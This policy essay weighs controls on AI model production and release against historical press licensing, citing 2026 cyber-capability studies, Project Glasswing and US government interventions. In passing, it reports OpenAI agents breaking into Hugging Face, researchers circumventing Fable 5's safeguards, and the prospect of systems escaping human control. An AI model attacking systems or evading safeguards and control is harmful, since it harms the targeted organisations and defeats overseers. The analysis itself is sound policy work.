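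*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten in its tests of models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from novice to expert. It also tested them on simulated networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On the long attack, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks lack the active defenders of a real company.

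These figures all compare release dates. Developers also have stronger models that they have not released, such as the one that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing models than these figures indicate.

Six months is too short for falling costs to explain the spread. A capability that cost $100 million to train would still cost about $58 million six months later at the slow end of the published range of cost declines, and $13 million at the fast end. The abilities reach the public early because well-funded companies train models and then give them away. This weakens the argument that controls would require inspecting everyone, at least for the first year or two. A government that wanted to slow the spread would mainly have to influence a limited number of companies, although several of the most important are Chinese.

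### The case for nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) defend a policy of nonproliferation aimed at what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorists and small pariah states. They start from the example of weapons of mass destruction. States have restricted fissile material, chemical precursors and dangerous pathogens for decades, and Hendrycks and colleagues credit export controls with helping to keep catastrophes rare.

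One proposal has three layers of protection. Governments would track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, since chips are a physical bottleneck. Developers would guard their models' parameters and research ideas against theft. Companies that offer models to the public would filter dangerous requests and check the identity of customers, such as virologists, who need sensitive abilities for legitimate work. States would also agree to ban publishing the parameters of any model with an expert virologist's skills.

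Their reasons for focusing on terrorists are plausible. A state can deter another state by threatening to retaliate, but a terrorist group may not care. A published model cannot be recalled, and because a pathogen copies itself, a single successful attack could be enough. They also think rival powers could agree on this much, because the United States cooperated with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of self-preservation.

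Hendrycks and colleagues propose a more modest policy than the word "nonproliferation" suggests. They aim only to stop well-resourced terrorists from getting a model and employees from leaking one on principle. They don't try to keep the technology from China, because they think that securing a laboratory against a superpower's spies could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend.

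Their argument for controlling chips is less convincing for this purpose. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train models and the models' scores on standard tests, and infer that a group without chips will lack dangerous abilities. More compute does make a better model at any given time, but the correlation does not show that an ability which needs 10,000 chips this year will still need them in three years, and an attacker who wants only that ability can wait. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a policy of denial is brittle, because a society that relied on it has few other defences ready if one company's parameters leak.

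The proposed ban on publishing dangerous models holds up better because it addresses the route by which abilities now spread fastest. But it would need Chinese cooperation, and even the White House's own voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models for cyber risk reportedly did not cover open-weight models as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

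### Controls that buy time

"Controls fail" can mean that they never work or that they stop working after a while. The three premises support only the second claim. A control that works for a limited time can still be useful if other protections are in place before it fails.

Toner builds her proposal on this point. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, because the public knows by then what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She would have developers lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a time, which delays wide availability, and by testing for dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Some developers already test early whether a model helps novices make biological weapons. She objects to denying access permanently, but she has found that many people who call for nonproliferation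 want, when pressed, a delay of a year or two, which is close to what she wants.

Toner also criticises opponents of nonproliferation who show that it won't work and stop there, because the danger remains. Rules on use may also fail, because offenders abroad are hard to prosecute. Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor all put their main hope in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source.

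The buffer should therefore be compared with the time a defence takes. Defending against hacking means finding the flaws in a piece of software, writing fixes and getting users to install them before attackers have the same tools. To defend against a pandemic, a country might have to build vaccine factories and stockpile protective equipment, which takes much longer than fixing a program. AISI's tests do not show whether open-weight models are as close behind in biology as in hacking, but if they are, a six-month buffer would cover little of that work. The case for keeping models private longer is stronger in biology than in hacking.

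### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish without human help. It withheld the model from general sale and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. Anthropic said at the time that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely. No law required the restriction, so the episode tests whether a delay is useful, not whether a government could impose one.

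Mythos Preview's lead over other laboratories' models lasted a few weeks at most. Epoch AI lists 23 April as the release date of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and AISI says that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview represent two of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. But GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's servers, where the company could monitor customers and cut off their access.

The lead over people with downloaded models lasted longer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had published the model's parameters by late August, after two weeks of testing with vetted security partners. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. By that account, the lead lasted between four and five months. But if Epoch AI's measurement is right and GLM-5.3 was six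 to seven months behind closed models when it came out, it matched those of January or February, and defenders with Mythos Preview may have kept some advantage into the autumn.

The timing was not very surprising. AISI's lag of four to seven months, counted from April, gives a date between August and November, and GLM-5.3 arrived at the early end of that range. The institute had warned in July, however, that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the latest jump.

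Defenders used the time very unevenly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts Mozilla's total for April at 423 security fixes, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

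Open-source software did much worse. Volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by May, and by the model's estimate, 6,202 of the flaws it found were of high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these, judged 90.6% to be real, and confirmed the severity rating for 62.4%. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had fixes. Bruce Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain.

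Anthropic had already responded to part of this. It said that many of its reports were less than 90 days old, the usual wait before a finder makes a flaw public, and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it also admitted that it was adding to the work of people who were already overworked, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

Figures from later in the year make the age of the reports a weaker excuse for the unfixed flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* counts just over 9,300 fixes, about 7% of the flaws, though with data from only 33 organisations. Even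 if every fix had gone to a serious flaw, more than 70% of the serious ones would have remained.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a bleaker count of the findings that Anthropic itself has reported. By 9 November there were 37,966, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September the list had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. About 1,650 of the findings were duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Some fixes may have gone unannounced, but these would have to be very common to change the conclusion that few findings have been fixed.

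Mozilla pays people to repair its own code, while volunteers have to check strangers' reports and write fixes in their spare time. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for how companies that used its commercial scanning tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The 90-day convention also used up much of the buffer. If Anthropic found a flaw after late May and the maintainer took the full 90 days, GLM-5.3 was already available for download when the period ended.

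A fix doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it, and publishing it shows attackers where to look. Anthropic's researchers found that its models can often work backwards from a published fix to a working attack, and Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 can do this too. The buffer therefore has to last until users install the fix.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders, so restricting such tools would be counterproductive. The Firefox case supports the first claim. The open-source results suggest that the advantage goes to defenders who can act on what they find. There is little sign so far that attackers are exploiting flaws before defenders fix them. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that it traced to Anthropic, but many of the uncatalogued ones remain unfixed.

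Restricted access also hinders defenders. Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's runaway agents in July, and its chief executive told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can stop millions. A critic quoted in the same article replied that a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Anthropic widened access in October, with separate tiers for defensive work, authorised attacks on a client's systems, and tests of infrastructure such as power grids.

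A longer delay alone would not have rescued the open-source projects. With 15 fixes recorded in about two months, several more years at that rate would hardly have reduced the backlog. More money and staff for maintainers would probably have helped more than extra months, as would a filter that sent them fewer bad reports. The work also starts again with each new model. Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* reports that in October an unreleased Claude model found a further set of flaws in Google's Chrome browser, 62 of which Google had catalogued and patched. Attackers with tools like Mythos Preview might never have found those flaws, but on present trends they will have better tools within months.

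### Risks from the most advanced systems

Toner says her argument does not apply to frontier targets, and she considers some of the measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* promising when a government aims them at the frontier. Export controls might well reduce the number of organisations that can assemble hundreds of thousands of chips, even though they cannot stop someone from putting eight in a basement.

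She also does not apply it to systems that act against their developers' wishes. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. The July attack on Hugging Face is a small example of a harm that did not depend on capabilities spreading, since OpenAI had kept the main model involved to itself.

The separation is less clear over a longer period. If systems become able to escape human control at some level of ability, the first to do so will be at the frontier, and a government can find it by watching the largest clusters. But the cost of reaching that level will fall, as it does for any fixed capability. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from largely the same facts as Narayanan and Kapoor but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that because costs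 fall and copies are hard to trace, governments that might one day want to stop dangerous models should preserve their ability to do so now, before anyone trains one. He considers three events almost impossible to reverse: training such a model, releasing it, and discovering methods that make the next one cheaper.

If governments did decide to stop, Barnett would have them ban training above a set amount of compute, move all sizeable groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Without the last measure, developers could eventually reach the same capabilities while staying under the compute limit. Restricting research would require states to decide which improvements scientists may look for, and to check that rival states were enforcing the same limits.

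## Whether control of production concentrates power

Barnett's programme would give governments authority over which models companies train and which ideas researchers pursue. Some critics of production controls fear that kind of authority more than misuse. Howard's reply to the 2023 white paper centred on this fear. He warned that licences for developing models would leave the world's most powerful technology to a few companies and the officials who supervise them.

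### Howard's argument

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, whether it is a model, a computer or a pen.
2. A regulator who demands such a guarantee must keep the public away from the model itself and allow access only through a restricted service, as OpenAI did when it offered GPT-4 through ChatGPT.
3. Staff at the licensed companies still have the full model. They can fine-tune it, study its parameters and use it to build a better one, so the gap between them and everyone else grows.
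4. People who want money or power try to get across the gap. Some train their own models, some steal one, and others seek jobs at the companies or in the government departments that make the decisions.
5. The licensing board has the final say on who may build the technology, which could make it the most powerful group in the world.

The last step describes an extreme risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies or the faction it should supervise. One precedent is licensed printing, which gave a guild of London printers and booksellers a monopoly.

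The second step holds only if the regulator insists on certainty, and many production controls don't require it. A duty to contain a model during training leaves the developer free to publish it afterwards. A duty to test before release restricts access only if the results are bad. But a ban on publishing parameters, or a licence requirement for anyone who wants to match the best current models, would have the effect Howard describes. His argument is strong against the ban and the licence requirement but rather weak against testing, containment and reporting.

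A ban on publication would also widen the gap. Anyone who wants a full model can now download one that is only a few months behind. An effective ban would leave people who obey the law with old models, while Howard expects that thieves and hostile states would keep acquiring new ones.

Companies also create this division without a licence. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released a single underlying model in two forms on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the general public. A version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, much as Mythos Preview had in April. If a legislature does nothing, it will not prevent Howard's third step, but rivals will remain free to train a competing model and give it away, which a licence could forbid.

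Howard adds that concentration makes technology less safe, because a few suppliers are single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly worry that when many products rely on a few models, a flaw in one model exposes all the products built on it. But a fix to the model can also reach all of those products, whereas nobody could fix thousands of downloaded copies that way. After researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new filter, which now blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases.

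### Whether startups can bear the cost

Perault argues on more commercial grounds that rules on development would give large companies another advantage, because unlike startups, they can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law. Consumers would then have fewer products to choose from.

He doesn't estimate the cost, but the direction of the effect is plausible. If compliance cost every developer $2 million a year, a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research would lose 0.2% of that budget, and one that spends $10 million would lose 20%.

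Andreessen Horowitz, which published the essay, invests in startups and would gain from lighter rules on them. That doesn't make Perault wrong, and his opponents have interests too. Howard pointed out that many contributors to the white paper had ties to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by investors in those companies.

Perault concedes that startups already struggle to pay for computing power, skilled staff and infrastructure. These costs had limited the most advanced work in the United States to a handful of companies before Congress passed any licensing law. Legislators can also exempt small developers. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending threshold, for example, the smaller company above would pay nothing. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States can regulate AI at home without stifling competition, and that China and European states do so.

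An exemption answers Perault's objection better than Howard's. Under a licensing law with a high threshold, a newcomer could build small models freely but would need the board's permission once it was ready to challenge the leaders, so the board would still control the part of the market where the power is.

### The test for extraordinary intervention

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it has of three features. The first is that it is precautionary, acting on expected harm rather than harm that has occurred, especially when less restrictive options exist. The second is that it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal misuses. The third is that it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration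 or an executive order. None of these features rules a measure out, but each raises the standard of justification.

Narayanan and Kapoor place voluntary pre-release testing fairly low on this scale and call export controls on chips a modest intervention. A serious attempt at nonproliferation would rank much higher, because the government would need lasting authority over which models anyone may release. They ask advocates of nonproliferation to say in advance how far they would go, including whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict where AI researchers may travel. If advocates don't set these limits, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the demands to escalate as models improve.

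The second feature depends on who caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with misuse, to which a developer contributes at most indirectly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody outside the company had misused them. A duty to contain models in training would burden the party responsible, and since July it would also respond to harm that has already happened. By this test, such a duty is a fairly ordinary measure, provided a legislature enacts it.

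### The American interventions of June and July 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which officials help to choose. The scheme is voluntary, and a clause states that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing.

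Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

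The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as close to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code.

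The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports the terms in the commerce secretary's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

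While those controls were in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 initial partners and that the government had to approve each one. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

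General release followed on 9 July, after government tests for which OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a source who said the administration had given OpenAI permission. A White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted."

### Licensing without a statute

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that none of the administration's steps creates a licensing regime on its own, but together they amount to one. He argues that a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will not treat the next request as optional. He imagines a president secretly giving one political party early access to a new model, or holding back one company's release while a rival in which his family has invested goes ahead. These cases are hypothetical,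 but if they happened, a secret process would not reveal them.

The legal basis for the June order was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company needs a licence to export something. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question. The user never receives the model's parameters or source code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The letter also covered all foreign nationals, although the regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries.

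Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the order. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. An order can therefore achieve its purpose before a court decides whether it is lawful. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

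Later events fit parts of Howard's prediction. On 1 August the administration finished its framework for reviewing models but did not publish it. Officials previewed it to selected technology companies and left out most smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it, but it was still secret when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) appeared in mid-October. Even a startup that can afford to comply with a rule cannot plan for it if only its competitors have read it.

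The Commerce Department centre that tests models for the government is also vulnerable to pressure. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Some critics fear that politics or deference to the industry will influence its findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more money. Howard imagined ambitious people fighting over a powerful board, but a weak one may be easier to capture.

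### Whether a statute would cure the problem

Narayanan and Kapoor's test helps separate the objections to controlling releases from the objections to doing so without legislation. Their three features apply roughly as follows to the measures of June 2026, which they did not rate themselves. The last row adds a hypothetical law.

| Measure | Precautionary? | Restricts people not responsible for the harm? | Bypasses normal process? |
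|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing under the June order | Yes | Slightly, if companies can really decline | Partly, as an executive order without compulsion |
| Export-control order against Anthropic | Mostly: a demonstrated weakness but no reported attack | Yes, including every customer | Yes |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes, through an informal request |
| A law that lets the government block a release on published grounds | Yes | Yes | No |

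Legislation changes only the last column, but most of the complaints about June concern that column: secret criteria, a private settlement, no clear route of appeal and the suspicion of a grudge. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the export order. Several critics accept some government control over releases. Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks security review before release is reasonable in principle. She notes that the government has long published the thresholds that trigger export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

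Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. This would not reassure Howard, who expects established companies to do well under licensing.

Under the Atlantic Council's more specific proposals, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The testing centre would make the findings, and the export-control office could act only on those findings. Under these rules, the June order would have required evidence that Anthropic says did not exist.

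If officials do nothing, a developer that needs a licence must wait, whereas a developer subject only to a power to block can go ahead with its release. A slow or hostile licensing agency can therefore ruin a newcomer without ever refusing it. Under a power to block, the government has to justify stopping a release, so officials would have far fewer favours to sell and companies would have less reason to capture them. The drawback is that a dangerous model could get out because nobody examined it in time, which matters most for open-weight models.

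The evidence from 2026 therefore counts mainly against controls that have no basis in law. It doesn't show that controls with a legal basis would be safe from capture, because the United States hasn't tried them. Bills are before Congress, but Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the many veto points in American government make unilateral action tempting. The administration has continued to make agreements with large companies. On 3 December officials discussed a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

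Rules on use would not remove the danger of favouritism either. The Pentagon could apply its supply-chain label without controlling how anyone makes or releases a model, and a government can also choose whom to prosecute. But there are so few frontier developers that one letter to one company was enough to take a product away from what Anthropic says were hundreds of millions of people. Supporters value production controls because they are easy to enforce against a few companies, but that would also make them useful to a government that wanted to punish a critic.

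## What the history of printing shows

For more than a century, an English government could silence a critic by putting his printer out of business. Parliament let that power lapse in 1695, an obvious precedent for anyone who wants the law to leave AI developers alone. Brookings' *Gutenberg’s message to the AI era* (2024) draws a similar lesson from European printing as a whole. The argument goes roughly like this:

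1. Rulers and churches tried to control the printing press.
2. They failed, because anyone could copy Gutenberg's design, and within fifty years every major European city had printers.
3. They came to punish harmful publications instead.
4. AI is spreading in the same way, through models that anyone can download.
5. Governments should therefore supervise the effects of AI and stop trying to control the technology.

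The essay illustrates the third step with Pope Leo X's 1515 ban on publishing any book without the Church's approval. The example is odd because, although the ban did not restrict the presses themselves, it required permission in advance, which is what opponents of licensing AI models object to.

Controlling printing can mean limiting the number of presses, which is a production control, or banning particular books, which is a use rule even if a censor applies it before publication. England tried both at once, while the Catholic Church relied mainly on banning books.

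### How England controlled its printers

In 1557 the Crown chartered the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, bookbinders and booksellers. According to History of Information, the charter allowed the company to seize illicit editions and stop the publication of unlicensed books. This gave the Crown inspectors who knew the trade and protected the company's members from competitors.

The fullest version of the system was a 1637 decree of the Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury. Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637* reprints the text. Most of the decree's main rules have rough counterparts in proposals for AI.

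| Rule of 1637 | Rough counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Carpenters, smiths and letter founders had to tell the company who was buying a press or type | Chip sellers and cloud companies report large customers |
| Only 20 named master printers could work, besides the king's and the universities', with two presses each in most cases | A licence for each developer and a cap on its compute |
| Each printer gave a £300 bond not to print unlicensed books | Financial security against misuse |
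| An official approved each book before anyone printed it | Approval in advance for each use |
| Printers put their own name and the author's on every work | A mark showing which model produced an output |
| A churchman's deputy and a Stationer watched importers open their bales | Checks on foreign models |

The judges admitted that an earlier 1586 decree had not stopped people from printing seditious books. They blamed much of the "secret printing in corners" on unemployed journeymen (trained printers with no shop of their own) and ordered the masters to hire them. The cap on masters had probably made this problem worse, since it left skilled men with no lawful way to set up their own shops.

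The decree was in force for only four years before Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, according to the Grolier Club's *A decree of Starre-Chamber concerning printing*. Many more pamphlets appeared as the country moved towards civil war. George Thomason, a London bookseller, collected about 22,000 pamphlets, newspapers and other items over the next two decades. Parliament soon came to dislike the pamphlets too, and it restored licensing in 1643.

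### Milton's objections

John Milton replied in 1644 with *Areopagitica*, a pamphlet he published without a licence. Much of it is about whether licensing can work, although people remember it for the claim that truth will win an open contest with falsehood.

Milton pointed out that a royalist newspaper printed in Oxford reached London every week despite the licensers. Oxford was the king's wartime capital, and Parliament's officers could not search its printing houses. He added that bad ideas also spread through songs, plays and conversation, so a consistent censor would have to license those as well. He also argued that few able people would want to spend their days reading everything others hoped to publish, so the job would go to the ignorant or careless.

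John Milton wanted publishers to remain subject to the law. He supported an earlier rule that required names on publications, accepted that the authorities could suppress a harmful book after publication, and refused to extend toleration to Catholicism. In 1651 he became the licenser of a government newspaper himself.

His practical objections carry over to AI fairly well. Chinese open-weight models present much the same problem as the Oxford press did. His argument about truth and falsehood applies less widely, because he assumes that the danger in a book is a false opinion, which somebody can answer.

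### Why Parliament gave up licensing

After Charles II returned to the throne in 1660, he told the Commons that the liberty of the press had been a great cause of the rebellion against his father, according to Deazley's *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008). Parliament responded with *An Act for preventing the frequent Abuses in printing* (reproduced by British History Online). In the preamble, Parliament called limiting the number of presses the surest way to prevent seditious books. The Act kept the limit of 20 master printers, to be reached as existing ones died, and allowed only four makers of type. A printer who broke the law was barred from the trade for three years, and for life after a second offence. One clause exempted John Streater from the entire Act.

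The controls depended on people who did not always want to enforce them. Roger L'Estrange, who supervised the press for the king, thought the Stationers were undermining the controls they were supposed to apply. Parliament let the Act lapse in 1679, revived it in 1685, and had to decide in 1695 whether to renew it again.

The Commons refused, and the Lords tried to restore the Act. The Commons replied with a list of reasons, recorded in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 11*. The first was that the Act "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made". The Commons said it was meant to prevent seditious books but set no penalty for offenders, leaving them to be punished under the common law, which the courts could do without the Act.

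The complaint did not take account of the clause that barred offenders from working as printers, but its appeal to the common law is close to the third step of the argument from printing. Deazley finds, however, that most of the list concerned trade. The Stationers had a monopoly on the Latin classics and sold bad editions at high prices. The Commons took many of these complaints from the philosopher John Locke, a close friend of Edward Clarke, the member who presented the list. But Locke also argued for punishing people after publication. Free Speech History's *1695* quotes his view that a man should be free to print whatever he may say aloud, and answerable for both in the same way.

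The Act might have survived if the Stationers had run their monopoly better. Its end is therefore good evidence that a production control can enrich the companies it covers, which Howard and Perault fear could happen with AI. It is weaker evidence that governments cannot control presses.

### What replaced it

Printers soon set up in towns that the Act had closed to them, and London had a daily newspaper by 1702. The government turned to the law of seditious libel, which made it a crime to publish criticism likely to bring the state into contempt. Truth was no defence, and until 1792 judges rather than juries usually decided whether the words were seditious. Daniel Defoe stood in the pillory in 1703 for a satirical pamphlet about religious dissenters. In 1719 a young printer, John Matthews, was hanged for treason over a pamphlet supporting the exiled Stuarts.

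These were rules on use, and the penalties could be savage. Replacing permission before publication with punishment afterward did not make the state tolerant, but it did make publishing easier for people who stayed within the law or were willing to take a risk.

The state also used taxes and registration alongside punishment. In 1712 Parliament put a stamp tax on newspapers of a penny for a full sheet, plus a shilling for each advertisement. The tax, which lasted until 1855, made cheap newspapers harder to sell regardless of their content. In 1799, during the war with revolutionary France, Parliament required owners to register their presses and sellers of presses or type to record their buyers. This was a milder form of the 1637 rule for carpenters and smiths, introduced more than a century after licensing ended.

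The lapse also left the Stationers without legal protection for their books, and they lobbied for a replacement law. Their lobbying led to the Statute of Anne of 1710, the first modern copyright law, which gave authors or those who bought their rights 14 years of protection, renewable once.

### The Catholic Index

From 1544, Catholic universities, cities, inquisitors and popes issued lists of forbidden authors and books, known collectively as the Index. The lists did not generally limit who could own a press. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) tested whether they reduced the printing of books by the listed authors.

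A plain comparison of before and after would mislead, because readers lose interest in old books anyway. The study therefore compares listed authors with unlisted ones. In a 2023 draft, Becker and colleagues matched the names of 2,118 forbidden authors to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. For each list, they took the cities within 500 kilometres and estimated roughly this equation:

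printed = β × (listed author × after the list) + author, city and decade effects + controls

"Printed" is 1 if a city printed that author in that decade and 0 if not. The author effects account for some writers being more popular than others, and the city effects account for some cities printing more. β is the extra change for listed authors after the list came out.

Before the Paris list of banned books appeared in 1544, an author who would soon be on it had a 6.6% chance of being printed in a given city and decade. The list lowered that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or 23%. The lists of Louvain, Venice and Parma also had clear effects over each period tested. The Portuguese list had no effect that the method could detect, perhaps because inquisitors in nearby Spain had already frightened printers off.

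The effects were larger inside the state that issued the list. Dividing each estimated fall by the earlier chance of being printed gives these rough figures:

| List | Fall inside the issuing state | Fall elsewhere within 500 km |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 32% | 20% |
| Louvain, 1546 | 69% | 15% |
| Venice, 1549 | 94% | 20% |

Some of the percentages are calculated from a small base, so their exact size means little, but all three show the same pattern. A list needed a government willing to enforce it. Comino, Galasso and Graziano report in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* that Venice had very little censorship until 1547, when a shift in the European balance of power changed its relations with the papacy.

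Some of the results are less firm. In the 2021 version, the number of books by forbidden authors fell by more than two-thirds after the Paris list, relative to other authors' books. The later draft's main estimate for the number of editions implies a fall of about a third, with a wide margin of error. The data also measure only printing. A reader in Paris could still buy a book smuggled in from Geneva, and Protestantism survived.

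The lists probably did harm as well. Cities that printed more forbidden books attracted more notable people in the following decade, especially scholars, and according to the 2021 version, cities that printed a larger share of forbidden books grew faster. This part of the evidence is weaker, because a city that was becoming more tolerant or more prosperous might attract both scholars and daring printers.

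### The Ottoman case

The Ottoman Empire looks like the best example of a control on the press itself. European printing began around 1450, but nobody had official permission to print Turkish in Arabic letters in Istanbul until the 1720s, when Sultan Ahmed III granted it to İbrahim Müteferrika.

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, explain the delay by the sultan's need for religious support. Scholars and preachers taught people that he had a right to rule, which made taxes easier to collect. They owed their influence to teaching in person, and cheap books would have weakened it. Let θ stand for how freely people may use the press, with 1 meaning no use at all. The economy grows in proportion to θ, but the share of it that the ruler can collect changes with a number γ, which is negative if printing undermines his authority:

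ruler's income = constant × θ × e^(γθ)

If γ is −0.5, the ruler's income peaks when θ is 2, so he permits some printing and forbids the rest. If γ is −1.2, any printing lowers his income, so he bans it. If γ is close to zero, he lets people print what they like. Coşgel and colleagues argue that European rulers were closer to the last case because they had depended less on the Church for their authority since the late thirteenth century. Europe's many rival states also made suppression harder, since a printer could move from one to another.

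The theory explains why the same sultans adopted firearms quickly, which general hostility to new technology would not explain. But nobody can measure γ for a fifteenth-century sultan, so the model shows that the explanation is coherent but not that it is true.

There is also some doubt about what the sultans forbade. Many histories say that Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and that his son renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death. Coşgel and colleagues report that no such edicts have been found, though they think some severe restriction existed, partly because the permission of the 1720s describes printing as something that would "not again be hidden". *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to a rumour among early modern Europeans. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz concludes that the surviving sources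 do not support it.

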